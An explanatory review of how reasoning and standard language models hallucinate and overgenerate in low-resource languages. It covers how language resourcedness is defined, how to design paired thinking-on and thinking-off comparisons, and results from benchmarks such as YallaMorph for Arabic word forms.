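# Hallucination and overgeneration by reasoning and standard language models in low-resource languages

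## What hallucination, overgeneration, reasoning model and low-resource language mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of text, much of it in English. In languages that make up little of that text, the model can write sentences that look right to someone who does not know the language but contain words or forms that do not exist in it.

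A model can make this kind of error with the Arabic noun *maktab*, "office", which is masculine and has no feminine form. Many Arabic nouns form a feminine by adding an ending, and a model that applies this rule to *maktab* produces *maktaba*, a real word that means "library". Reda, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) use this example in *YallaMorph*, a large test of Arabic word forms, to explain null items, which are test items with no valid output. Of 100 wrong answers they sampled from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on words without attached particles, 41 supplied a form where none is valid. Standard Arabic has a fairly large supply of text, so the example is weak evidence of how scarcity affects these errors.

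### Hallucination

Hallucination is fluent output that is false, goes beyond the source the model was working from, or is invalid in the language. The definition excludes garbled text, which is also an error but few readers would mistake for a good answer.

A factual error is a false claim, whatever source the model had, while a faithfulness error is a claim that contradicts the source or goes beyond it. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) gives an example of each. A model that places the Eiffel Tower in London makes a factual error, and a model that summarises a passage on climate change and adds a claim the passage lacks makes a faithfulness error, even though the added claim may well be true. A summary that copies a mistake from its source is faithful but contains a factual error.

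Linguistically invalid output is a separate kind of error, such as an invented word, a forbidden inflection, or *maktaba* offered as the feminine of *maktab*. Checking for it requires a grammar, a dictionary or a competent speaker rather than an encyclopedia. Evaluations built for English can largely ignore such errors, but a small count by Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, suggests that ignoring them is risky in other languages. They counted fluency errors and factual errors separately in 100 model outputs for each of nine languages. Spanish and French had one fluency error each, compared with 66 and 57 factual errors. Finnish had 16 fluency errors, Czech had 24, and Basque had 68, more than its 46 factual errors. The project used 38 models spread across its languages, so the counts reflect differences between models as well as between languages. They also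 do not isolate the effect of reasoning.

The same project shows why a study must report its criterion for hallucination alongside its numbers. Its annotators marked as hallucinated any content stating facts that a reference Wikipedia page did not support. They had the page in front of them, while the model had been given only the question. Under that rule, a wrong Basque case ending does not count as a hallucination.

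### Overgeneration

Overgeneration means producing more than the task allows. The term's oldest use is in linguistics, where a grammar overgenerates if its rules produce forms that speakers reject. For example, a rule that forms every English past tense with *-ed* produces *goed*. The feminine form of *maktab* is the same kind of error.

In tasks that allow several correct answers, overgeneration means producing surplus candidates. Reda and colleagues accept more than one form for 3.2% of their items. Jais-8B, a model built for Arabic, gave several forms for 27.2% of items when the instructions were in English and for 17.6% when they were in Arabic. Extra candidates improve the chance of being marked correct under lenient scoring, where one match is enough, but incorrect ones lower precision, the share of candidates that are correct.

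Translation and summarisation systems overgenerate when they add content. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) tests for this by checking whether the output follows from a reference, which for translation can be the source sentence or a correct translation of it. If the output does not follow, it contains something extra. For example, "My tie is blue" passes when the reference is "my tie is the color of the sky", because the reference implies it. The test does not check whether the reference follows from the output, so a translation that drops half of the source can pass.

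That paper reports the first round of Helsinki-NLP's *SHROOM Shared-Task Series on Hallucinations and Related Observable Overgeneration Mistakes*, a series of contests with the word in its name. In a shared task, research teams run their systems on the same data and the organisers score them. For the 2024 round, five annotators judged each of 4,000 outputs from translation, paraphrasing and definition-writing systems. They were split on roughly 30% of the outputs, an early sign that what counts as hallucination is partly a matter of judgement. All the outputs were in English, although some were translations from low-resource languages.

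Mu-SHROOM followed in 2025 and is the source of the Basque count above. It covered 14 languages and moved to general-purpose language models. The 43 participating teams were asked to mark the exact characters that were hallucinated. A related contest, SHROOM-CAP, dealt with scientific text, and Helsinki-NLP announced a further round, ν-SHROOM, for 2026. The 2024 and 2025 rounds were contests in detecting hallucinations and were not designed to measure whether reasoning models produce more or fewer of them.

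### Tokens, training and reasoning

Language models read and write tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, learns them mostly from high-resource languages and tends to break unfamiliar words into smaller pieces. The same sentence therefore usually takes more tokens in Icelandic than in English.

The token-level rate is the number of hallucinated tokens divided by all tokens produced. The answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated token. Thoresen and Smart warn that splitting words into more tokens creates more chances for a hallucination label and may inflate the token-level rate in low-resource languages. The size of that effect is uncertain because the extra tokens also enlarge the denominator. The choice of rate can also reverse a ranking. In their Icelandic results, Qwen3-14B had 17% of its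 tokens and 26% of its answers marked as hallucinated, while the larger Cogito-Qwen-32B had 18% of both. A detector made these marks. Detectors are trained classifiers or language models acting as judges that label output as hallucinated or not, and they make errors.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and most of what it knows about a language's words and grammar comes from this stage. Post-training then shapes how it behaves. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The problems often come from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. A model can improve a great deal on such problems without seeing any more text in a low-resource language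 such as Icelandic.

A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes on the way to its answer. A reasoning model has been trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, and a standard model has not. Users can also ask a standard model to work step by step, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. This does not make it a reasoning model, and results from such prompting do not carry over to reasoning training. In *BenHalluEval*, Adib, Sani and colleagues (2026) tested chain-of-thought prompting on models asked to detect hallucinations in Bengali. It changed how often the models answered yes or no but did not consistently make them better at telling hallucinated answers from correct ones.

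Some models can run in a thinking mode, where they write a chain of thought before answering, or a non-thinking mode, where they skip it. Comparing the two modes is close to a controlled experiment, since the model's size, tokenizer and pretraining stay the same. Both reasoning and standard models may also abstain, by declining to answer or by saying that no valid answer exists. Abstaining is the correct response to a null item.

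### How researchers decide that a language is low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text, or little annotated data (examples people have labeled with the right answer) for training and testing. There is no generally accepted threshold. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of 80,314 papers in the main archive of language-processing research. They found that papers had called 1,073 languages low-resource or used a similar term for them. These languages have between a few hundred and more than a billion speakers. Hämäläinen (2021), in *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!*, had already complained that researchers apply the term to Chinese, Dutch and Finnish alike.

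One common measure of a language's resources is its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train models on. Common Crawl uses a language detector to identify the main language of each HTML page. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages, lists these shares next to speaker numbers, and the two often don't match. English has 41% of the pages and German 6%. Icelandic, with 370,000 speakers, has 0.038%, while Tagalog, with some 80 million, has 0.010%. Burkert and colleagues attribute Tagalog's low share to the Philippine web being largely in English. The detector probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, so small shares are rough figures.

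Cut-offs on this scale are a convention. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) calls a language high-resource above 1% of Common Crawl and low-resource below 0.1%, which puts Bengali and Swedish in the middle band. Its appendix also reproduces the language groups of a separate safety test, which class Bengali as low-resource. Basque, at 0.049%, would be low-resource by the Common Crawl cut-off, but *MLAIRE* (2026) lists it as high-resource because that study relies mainly on a six-class scale that Joshi and colleagues built in 2020 from the volume of labelled and unlabelled data.

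Other studies judge a language's resources by the size of its Wikipedia. *Which Are the Low-Resource Languages of the Semantic Web?* (2026) calls a language low-resource only if it is in the bottom quarter for both Wikipedia articles and entries in structured databases. The Wikipedia copy used in *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) has 41.5 million documents in English, 767,000 in Bengali and 272,000 in Finnish. Although Bengali has nearly three times as many documents as Finnish, it has far fewer per speaker.

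Bengali has more than 270 million speakers, but *A Unified Denoising and Adaptation Framework for Self-Supervised Bengali Dialectal ASR* (2025) still classes it as low-resource, because speech recognition needs annotated recordings and Bengali has few good public ones. Plain text is also scarce compared with English. *Structural Silence* (2026) compares a large Bengali collection of 30 billion tokens with an English one of about 2 trillion, a ratio of 1 to 67, though the figure is approximate and separate projects built the two collections. Speakers contribute training data only if they write online in the language and somebody collects and annotates the result.

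Thoresen and Smart call Danish, which has about six million speakers, "lower-resource" in comparison with English and German. The label doesn't imply an absolute shortage of resources. The labels for Danish and Bengali are therefore based on different standards, so they can't be used to rank the two languages. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) objects that calling Bengali or Finnish low-resourced relies on a personal scale or on English as the benchmark.

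For an evaluation, the useful measure of a language's resources is the one closest to the task. Massoud and Ahmadi combined six kinds of resource into a single score and compared it with model performance across languages. For translation, the combined score had a correlation of 0.37 with performance, while presence in large text collections alone had a correlation of 0.49. For reading comprehension, the best single predictor was the amount of parallel text (sentences paired with their translations), with a correlation of 0.69. These correlations are across languages and don't measure reasoning.

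### The question for a comparison

Published groupings of models can mislead in the same way as published groupings of languages. Adib and colleagues group DeepSeek-R1-14B and GPT-4.1 mini as "reasoning-oriented", although GPT-4.1 mini has no trained reasoning phase. On Bengali question answering, GPT-4.1 mini had an error score of 15.6 and DeepSeek-R1-14B had 38.6, on a scale where lower is better and blind guessing scores 50. This gap does not show that reasoning hurts, because the two models come from different companies and differ in their training data, and either difference could explain it.

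Burkert and colleagues come closer to a clean test, because they ran some models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning reliably improved translation. Its effect on spotting grammatical errors was smaller, and for some models it was negative. Both results concern the quality of translations and yes-or-no judgements, so they don't show how often a model invents a form or adds content. It therefore remains unclear whether reasoning itself causes reasoning and standard models to produce invalid output at different rates in a low-resource language, or whether the models differ in something else.

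## Choosing a reasoning model and a standard model that can be fairly compared

A comparison isolates the effect of reasoning only if little else differs between the two models. The best design is to run one model with its thinking mode on and then off. The next best is to compare two models built from the same pretrained base. The weakest is to sort unrelated models into a reasoning group and a standard group, because the groups differ in many other ways.

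### What each design isolates

Turning a model's reasoning on or off leaves the model itself unchanged. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, only the prompt changes. To turn reasoning off, the template adds an empty reasoning block after the question, and the model goes straight to its answer. Experimenters can control most of the other differences, such as the limit on output length and the temperature, which sets how randomly the model chooses each token. Once those match, the remaining gap between the two modes comes from writing a chain of thought before the answer.

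Comparing two modes of the same model can miss effects of reasoning training, however, because both modes use the weights that this training changed. If training on mathematics problems made the model more likely to guess, it would probably guess more in both modes, and the comparison would not reveal the change.

Comparing a reasoning model with a standard model built on the same base can show the effect of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model that shares a base with the standard model DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B is a reasoning model that shares a base with the standard model Qwen2.5-32B. The models in each pair have the same pretraining and tokenizer. But their post-training differs in more than reasoning, and post-training also affects answer length, how well a model follows instructions and how readily it abstains.

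One model of a pair may also see more of the test language during post-training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) further trained four models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. A language model then judged the grammar of each model's Greek on 58 items. NVIDIA's NemotronH went from 13 grammatical answers to 27, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6 went from 41 to 42. Half of the 118,092 training examples were ordinary exchanges without reasoning, nearly all in Greek. NemotronH may therefore have improved because it saw more Greek rather than because it learned to reason.

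Chance in training can also make two models score differently. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one version of Qwen3.6 three times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the starting values and the order of the data. The three versions scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same Greek questions. This 7.7-point range was wider than any difference they had seen between single runs with different training data. Three runs are too few to measure the effect precisely, but a gap of a few points between two separately trained models could be chance. Switching one model between reasoning and standard modes avoids this problem because it requires no retraining.

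An evaluator can run three conditions if the developer offers them all: the standard model, the reasoning model with thinking off, and the reasoning model with thinking on. The difference in results between the first two reflects the difference in post-training, while the difference between the last two reflects the chain of thought.

Turning on "thinking" in a product may switch to a different model instead of changing the mode of the same one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with GPT-5, describes a fast model, gpt-5-main, a separate reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, and a router that chooses between them for each request. A test that turns thinking on and off in such a product compares two models, so evaluators should check the documentation and request each model by name.

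Comparing a group of reasoning models with a group of unrelated standard models shows little about the effect of reasoning. Adib and colleagues' Bengali test did this, and also counted GPT-4.1 mini, a standard model, as a reasoning model. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) also compared unrelated models when it tested them on simulated worlds whose exact state is known. On questions about long command-line sessions, reasoning models answered 5.9% to 21.0% wrongly and standard models 26.3% to 56.5%. But the reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens and the standard models only 256, and Liu and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison. In the grid-based game worlds, Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking off had an error rate of 5.9%, lower than that of every reasoning model except GPT-5.5.

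Sometimes unrelated models are the only choice, for instance when the best model for a language has no reasoning version. The results can still help someone decide which model to use, but they can't show that reasoning caused any difference between the models.

### Counting the answers that thinking changes

Average accuracy can stay the same while thinking changes many individual answers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, therefore compared the two modes question by question. They sorted questions into four groups and reported each group's share of the total as a transition ratio. In the notation below, 0 means wrong and 1 means right, with the non-thinking answer first:

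- r₀₀: wrong in both modes
- r₀₁: wrong without thinking, right with it
- r₁₀: right without thinking, wrong with it
- r₁₁: right in both modes

The four ratios add up to 1. Accuracy without thinking is r₁₀ + r₁₁, and accuracy with thinking is r₀₁ + r₁₁, so the change in accuracy is r₀₁ − r₁₀. This change shows only the difference between gains and losses. Two invented models on a test of 100 items illustrate the problem.

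| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in both modes | 39 | 20 |
| Wrong, then right with thinking | 1 | 20 |
| Right, then wrong with thinking | 1 | 20 |
| Right in both modes | 59 | 40 |
| Accuracy without thinking | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy with thinking | 60% | 60% |

Models A and B both score 60%, with or without thinking. Thinking has little effect on Model A's answers, but it changes 40 of Model B's, and a third of the answers Model B got right without thinking become wrong.

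Wang and colleagues found a real case of this with the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, thinking changed 4.09% of the answers from wrong to right and 4.10% from right to wrong. Accuracy was almost the same, at 14.94% without thinking and 14.93% with it, even though thinking led the model to give wrong answers to more than a quarter of the questions it had answered correctly without it.

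Their main test used five sizes of Qwen3 and TriviaQA, a collection of English trivia questions. The last column below is r₁₀ / (r₁₀ + r₁₁), calculated from their ratios.

| Parameters | r₀₀ | r₀₁ | r₁₀ | r₁₁ | Share of right answers that thinking spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 62.98% | 12.32% | 5.38% | 19.32% | 22% |
| 4 billion | 48.06% | 12.15% | 5.83% | 33.96% | 15% |
| 8 billion | 36.08% | 11.74% | 7.50% | 44.68% | 14% |
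| 14 billion | 30.43% | 10.45% | 6.75% | 52.36% | 11% |
| 32 billion | 28.60% | 10.22% | 6.27% | 54.92% | 10% |

Thinking helped on balance at every model size, by between 3.7 and 6.9 points. The smallest model lost the largest share of its right answers, but its r₁₀ was the lowest because it had few right answers to lose. Even a large model may start with few right answers in a low-resource language, so a study should report both r₁₀ and the share of right answers lost.

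The balance also depends on the task. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 9.42% and lost 8.12%, so thinking barely helped overall. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, losses stayed below 2% at every size. Wang and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought can derive the answer to a maths problem from the question, but cannot supply a fact the model has not learned. In one of their examples, a model correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island. With thinking on, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

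Some reversals happen by chance, because the model picks tokens partly at random in both modes and can answer the same question differently in two runs of the same mode. If thinking has no effect and a model gets a question right 80% of the time in either mode, the chance that it is right without thinking and wrong with thinking is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. The chance of the opposite change is also 16%. An evaluator can measure how often chance reversals occur by running one mode twice and counting the reversals between the two runs.

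Repeated sampling also shows which questions the modes consistently differ on. To collect training data, Wang and colleagues asked each question six times in each mode. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they kept a question only if one mode was nearly always right and the other nearly always wrong. Only 5,660 of 76,523 questions passed.

They used those questions to train the model to avoid harmful thinking. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning compares each thinking answer with the average of a group of thinking answers. Wang and colleagues put six thinking answers and two non-thinking answers in each group. Let R be the score of one thinking answer, μ_T and μ_N the average scores with and without thinking, and α the share of thinking answers, here 0.75. The group average is αμ_T + (1 − α)μ_N, so the answer's expected advantage over the group is

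(R − μ_T) + (1 − α)(μ_T − μ_N).

The second term is negative when thinking does worse than answering directly, and training then favours thinking answers less. This training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six English question sets, when thinking, from 22.81% to 25.49%. Training on the same questions with only thinking answers reached 23.31%. The effect of thinking therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model, and a result for Qwen3 may not hold for another model family.

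To measure hallucination, transition ratios should separate right, wrong and abstained answers, which gives nine possible transitions. Wang and colleagues counted abstentions as wrong, so r₁₀ includes moves from a right answer to "I don't know" as well as moves to a false answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows how much this can matter, using two small reasoning models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini was right 24% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 26%, because o4-mini abstained on 1% and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 52%.

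### What paired tests have found in English

The paired results below show how much the effect of reasoning varies, but they all come from tests in English, so they can't be used as error rates for a low-resource language.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested the DeepSeek and Qwen pairs on six sets of questions that call for long answers, such as biographies. They scored the answers with VeriScore, an automatic tool that extracts the checkable claims from an answer and compares each with web search results. Factual precision is the share of claims that the search results support, and the detail level is the number of supported claims.

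Both reasoning models had lower precision than their standard counterparts on all six sets. QwQ-32B averaged 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. It made more supported claims per answer (27.3, compared with 21.9), but it added even more unsupported ones. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on both measures, with a precision of 44.7% compared with 55.0%, and 27.0 supported claims per answer compared with 30.7.

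Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick the better answer in each pair, and it picked QwQ-32B's 68% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 55% of the time. Judging only overall quality would therefore have missed the problem. However, no human checked the claims, and both reasoning models date from early 2025.

Chen and colleagues also made their own pair by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small standard model from Meta, to reason before answering. They rewarded answers that were factually precise and relevant. Precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0 per answer. They used VeriScore for both the reward and the final score, so part of the gain may come from fitting the tool. Still, the result is good evidence that learning to reason need not make a model less accurate. Separate causal tests are needed to show whether training on mathematics and code explains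 the losses in the other two pairs.

Liu and colleagues' simulated worlds make it possible to compare one model in two modes. The researchers count any answer that contradicts the state of the simulated world as a hallucination, including mistakes in counting and prediction. The table gives the error rates in the grid-based game worlds. Perceptual questions are about something in plain view, and causal questions are about what will happen next, such as which squares a flood will cover.

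| Model | Thinking | Perceptual errors | Causal errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 2.8% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | on | 1.1% | 24.0% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | 3.7% | 20.1% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | on | 1.7% | 25.2% | 6.4% |

Thinking reduced perceptual errors and increased causal ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that a longer chain of thought gives the model more chances to invent intermediate steps, but causal errors did not rise in their other worlds. On questions about chess positions, Sonnet's causal errors fell from 49.0% to 44.0% with thinking, and its total errors fell from 39.7% to 19.8%. In the command-line sessions, Sonnet's accuracy rose from 79.2% without thinking to 86.2% at the highest thinking setting, and it improved on every type of question.

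GPT-5.5 also did better overall on the command-line questions with thinking on than with it off. But on the questions whose correct answer was that nobody could tell, it did worse at three of the four thinking settings than with thinking off. These questions are the benchmark's closest match to null items, so a low-resource test should report null items separately.

OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 reasoning model did better than its standard model on short questions. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, while gpt-5-main answered 46% correctly and 47% incorrectly. The two models abstained about equally often, so the reasoning model's lower error rate came from more correct answers rather than more abstentions.

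For long answers, OpenAI had its o3 model list the claims in each answer and check them on the web. The table shows the percentage of claims with errors when the tested models had no web access. The models wrote detailed answers about concepts or objects for LongFact, and biographies for FActScore.

| Model | Type | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | standard | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
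| o3 | reasoning | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| gpt-5-main | standard | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | reasoning | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |

In the older generation, the reasoning model made over four times as many errors per claim on biographies as the standard model. In the GPT-5 generation, it made about half as many, and OpenAI found almost no difference on LongFact. Because the direction changed from one generation of a single company's models to the next, we can't safely assume that the reasoning model in a new pair will hallucinate more. The error rates OpenAI reported are also far lower than those Chen and colleagues found on similar questions. The two studies tested different models, but much of the gap probably comes from how they checked claims, so their figures can't be ranked together.

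Safety reports from 2026 suggest tracking how often models abstain. *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi's summary of Anthropic's report on that model, says that thinking improves answers, but that a higher effort setting often turns "I don't know" into a wrong answer. Similarly, Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.1 found that the model abstains less often on factual questions than the previous generation, Mythos 5, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones.

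*Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Anthropic also tested Claude Mythos Preview for factual hallucination in languages other than English, using ECLeKTic, a Google dataset in 12 languages. The questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. Running such questions with thinking on and off would extend the paired evidence beyond English.

### Settings for a test in a low-resource language

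Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek study is a useful guide to the settings, although it measured accuracy in mathematics, common sense and logic rather than hallucinations. Kirouane and Petrocheilos call Greek low-resource in their title and mid-resource in their discussion of earlier work. The same problems could be larger in a language with less text.

#### The output limit

Greek needs 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in the model families tested. A 4,000-token limit therefore leaves room for less than half as much reasoning in Greek as in English. If a model runs out of tokens before it answers, its result reflects the limit rather than how well it can answer.

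The token limit greatly affected the unmodified Qwen3.6's score. With thinking on and a limit of 1,536 tokens, the model failed to reach an answer on 670 of 1,000 Greek questions and scored 20.8. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it scored 77.2, higher than with thinking off. A researcher who tested only the lower limit would have concluded that thinking makes the model much worse at Greek.

A short trial run with a very high token limit shows how many tokens the model needs. The final limit should be high enough that the model almost always finishes, in both modes and in every language. Multiplying an English limit by 2.4 is only a rough guide, because the right multiplier depends on the language the model reasons in, which may not be the language of the question. Answers that the limit still cuts off should be counted separately, since an unfinished answer is neither a hallucination nor an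 abstention.

The amount of reasoning should be measured separately. Kirouane and Petrocheilos counted words, because counting tokens makes the same reasoning look more than twice as long in Greek. Token counts are still needed because they determine the cost and when a model reaches its token limit. The two counts do not always change together. After training to reason in Greek, NemotronH used about a third fewer words than before but nearly the same number of tokens (a median of 638 against 681). Qwen3.6 used a third as many tokens as before, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS used 1.6 times as many.

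Words are a poor unit for some languages, since one word in Turkish or Finnish can mean what takes several words in English. For such a language, an evaluator can translate the same passages into that language and English and compare the token counts.

#### The language of the prompt and of the reasoning

Both modes should get the same instructions in the same language, because the language of the instructions alone can change how much a model overgenerates, as it did for Jais-8B in Reda and colleagues' Arabic test. A test that also measures the effect of prompt language needs all four combinations of two languages and two modes.

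The language of the reasoning is harder to control. Kirouane and Petrocheilos counted a chain of thought as Greek if at least 90% of its letters were Greek, excluding code and formulas. None of the 1,000 chains from the unmodified Qwen3.6 met this standard, although all the questions were in Greek. Most had an English framework and mixed the Greek and Latin alphabets. When instructed to reason in Greek, the model still wrote 72% of its chains in English and none in Greek.

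Training changed this, and all four models then reasoned in Greek on about 98% of Greek questions. But when told to reason in English about a Greek question, GPT-OSS did so 62.5% of the time, Qwen3.6 44.8%, and the two NVIDIA models never. Because an instruction in the prompt doesn't reliably control the reasoning language, the evaluator has to measure that language in the output and report it. Counting letters works for Greek because it has its own alphabet, but Basque and Icelandic use the Latin alphabet and would need a language detector.

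It is unclear how much the reasoning language affects errors. An early comparison suggested that a trained model did 17.5 points worse in Greek than in English. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos kept the questions and the answer language the same and changed only the reasoning language, the difference shrank to 1.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. That result measures accuracy on reasoning problems, so it doesn't show whether a model that reasons in English invents more Greek words or inflections.

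#### Temperature

Developers often recommend different temperatures for a model's thinking and non-thinking modes. Wang and colleagues followed Alibaba's advice and used 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without. They also let the thinking mode choose from a wider range of likely tokens. These settings match how people use the model, but they add a second difference between the modes. Liu and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it, which removes most of the randomness. Using the same settings in both modes is better for testing the effect of reasoning alone. A second run can use the recommended settings, with several samples per question.

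#### Checking the switch and the scored text

The setting that turns thinking on or off can fail without an error message. In one of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's runs, a default in the prompt template turned thinking off, and four processors ran for four hours producing non-thinking answers that were saved under a file name for thinking ones. They noticed only because a repeat of an earlier measurement gave a very different result. GPT-OSS, by contrast, wrote a chain of thought for all 1,000 questions even with its reasoning effort set to "none", so it has no true non-thinking mode. Counting the non-empty chains of thought in each condition catches both faults.

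Reasoning can also get into the scored text by mistake. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's scorer at first treated GPT-OSS's chain of thought and its answer as one text. In a test of word forms, this mistake would make a reasoning model seem to overgenerate, because the model may try several forms in its reasoning before it settles on one. Only forms in the final answer should be scored, and any forms of interest in the reasoning should be counted separately.

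Finally, both modes should use the same answer format. Before a repair, the Greek-trained GPT-OSS left out the requested answer line on 70.2% of questions and scored 56.2, largely because the scorer could not find its answers. Format can also reverse a result. On common-sense questions, the trained models scored 3.0 points below the originals after long reasoning, but 1.7 points above them when the prompt asked for a single letter. Evaluations should therefore report the share of answers that ignore the format alongside the error rate. The scorer also has to follow the conventions of the language. In Greek, 17,500 is written as 17.500, and a scorer built for English read such numbers as decimals and marked five correct answers wrong.

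## Testing word forms and glosses against a grammar or dictionary

Some tasks have so few correct answers that a program can check them. A noun's accusative plural, for example, usually has one correct form, occasionally two and sometimes none. A translation can be correct in many ways, so a human reader or a detector has to score it, and both make mistakes. Word forms are therefore the clearest test of whether a model produces invalid output.

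The check can use a word list or a morphological generator, a program that stores a language's stems, endings and rules and produces every form of a given word. The generator is stricter, because a word list shows only whether a form exists. If a model gives *maktaba* as the feminine of *maktab*, a word list accepts it because *maktaba* means "library", but a generator does not produce it as a form of *maktab*. Word lists are still useful for translations and other free text, where nobody has specified which form the model should produce.

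Many low-resource languages have no generator. UniMorph, a public collection of inflection tables, covers 182 languages and can supply items with a known answer. It is a weaker source of null items, because a gap in a table may mean only that nobody recorded the form. A linguist or a competent speaker should confirm each null item before it goes into a test.

### How YallaMorph works

Reda and colleagues released YallaMorph in September 2026. They built it from CamelMorph, an open lexicon and generator for Modern Standard Arabic.

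1. They chose 4,795 lemmas, or dictionary words, with a balance of common and rare words and of regular and irregular stems.
2. They combined each lemma with grammatical features such as gender, number and case. For 475 of the lemmas they also added clitics, which are short words that Arabic writes as part of a neighbouring word, such as "and", "for" or "her".
3. The generator produced the correct form or forms for each combination, or "null" if the combination is impossible.
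4. Each model received the lemma, its part of speech, an English translation and the features, and had to return the form or the word "IMPOSSIBLE".

For example, the noun for "committee" in the nominative singular with "her" attached gives *lajnatuhā*, "her committee". The full set has about 4.4 billion combinations, so Reda and colleagues sampled 663,804 of them, consisting of 238,266 base words and 425,538 forms with clitics. The answer is null for 85,378 items, or 12.9%.

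Modern Standard Arabic is not low-resource by every criterion, and CamelMorph alone covers more than 100,000 of its lemmas. But 59.8% of the test items require a form absent from the large frequency list that Reda and colleagues used. The test therefore measures how models handle rare forms in a well-resourced language, which may differ from how they handle a low-resource language.

The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 51.9% of the items correctly when the prompt included ten worked examples. It scored 79% to 81% on forms that occur more than 100,000 times in the frequency list and 52.3% on forms that never occur.

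For these scores, an answer counts as correct only if it has the right diacritics, the marks for short vowels and doubled consonants that most Arabic text leaves out. When diacritics are ignored, GPT-5.4's score rises to 67.0%. Evaluators should report both scores, since a missing vowel mark is a much smaller error than an invented word.

### What happens on null items

GPT-5.4 correctly answered only 12.5% of the 85,378 null items, which are combinations with no valid form. It supplied a form for the remaining 74,700 or so. On items that do have a valid form, its accuracy works out to 57.7%. Rarity alone does not explain the gap, because the model was four times as accurate on valid forms absent from the frequency list as on null items.

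The prompt told the models to return "IMPOSSIBLE" where no form exists and not to invent forms. These scores can't show why GPT-5.4 seldom abstained despite that instruction.

Reda and colleagues also examined 100 wrong answers from each part of the test by hand.

| Type of error | Base words | With clitics |
|---|---|---|
| A form where none is valid | 41% | 13% |
| Wrong diacritics only | 29% | 39% |
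| Wrong stem or ending | 19% | 39% |
| No answer where a form exists | 10% | 5% |
| Other | 1% | 4% |

The share of forms for impossible combinations is lower with clitics because that part of the test leaves out nouns that have only one gender, a major source of null items. Applying the sample percentages to GPT-5.4's full error counts (41% of about 101,500 errors on base words and 13% of about 217,900 on forms with clitics) gives about 70,000 forms supplied for null items, close to the 74,700 calculated from the accuracy score. With samples of only 100, either percentage could be off by several points.

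Missed null items make up 23% of GPT-5.4's errors. Their share rises to 34% if the scorer ignores diacritics, because that removes many of the other errors but no missed null items.

The model also abstained in the wrong places. It gave no answer for 4.7% of all items, or about 31,200. Only about 10,700 of those were null items, so roughly two-thirds of its abstentions were on items that have a valid form. Qwen2.5-7B is a clearer example. It abstained on 11.2% of items, close to the correct 12.9%, but its accuracy on the whole test was only 4.5%. Even if every correct answer it gave was a null, at least 60% of its abstentions were wrong. An evaluation should therefore report how many null items the model recognised and how many valid items it wrongly called impossible, since the overall abstention rate shows neither.

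A single accuracy score can hide this. A program that always answered "IMPOSSIBLE" would score 12.9% on YallaMorph. With ten examples and English instructions, four of the seven models scored lower: Jais-70B (9.1%), ALLaM-7B (4.7%), Qwen2.5-7B (4.5%) and Jais-8B (3.4%). Evaluations should report accuracy on null items and valid items separately.

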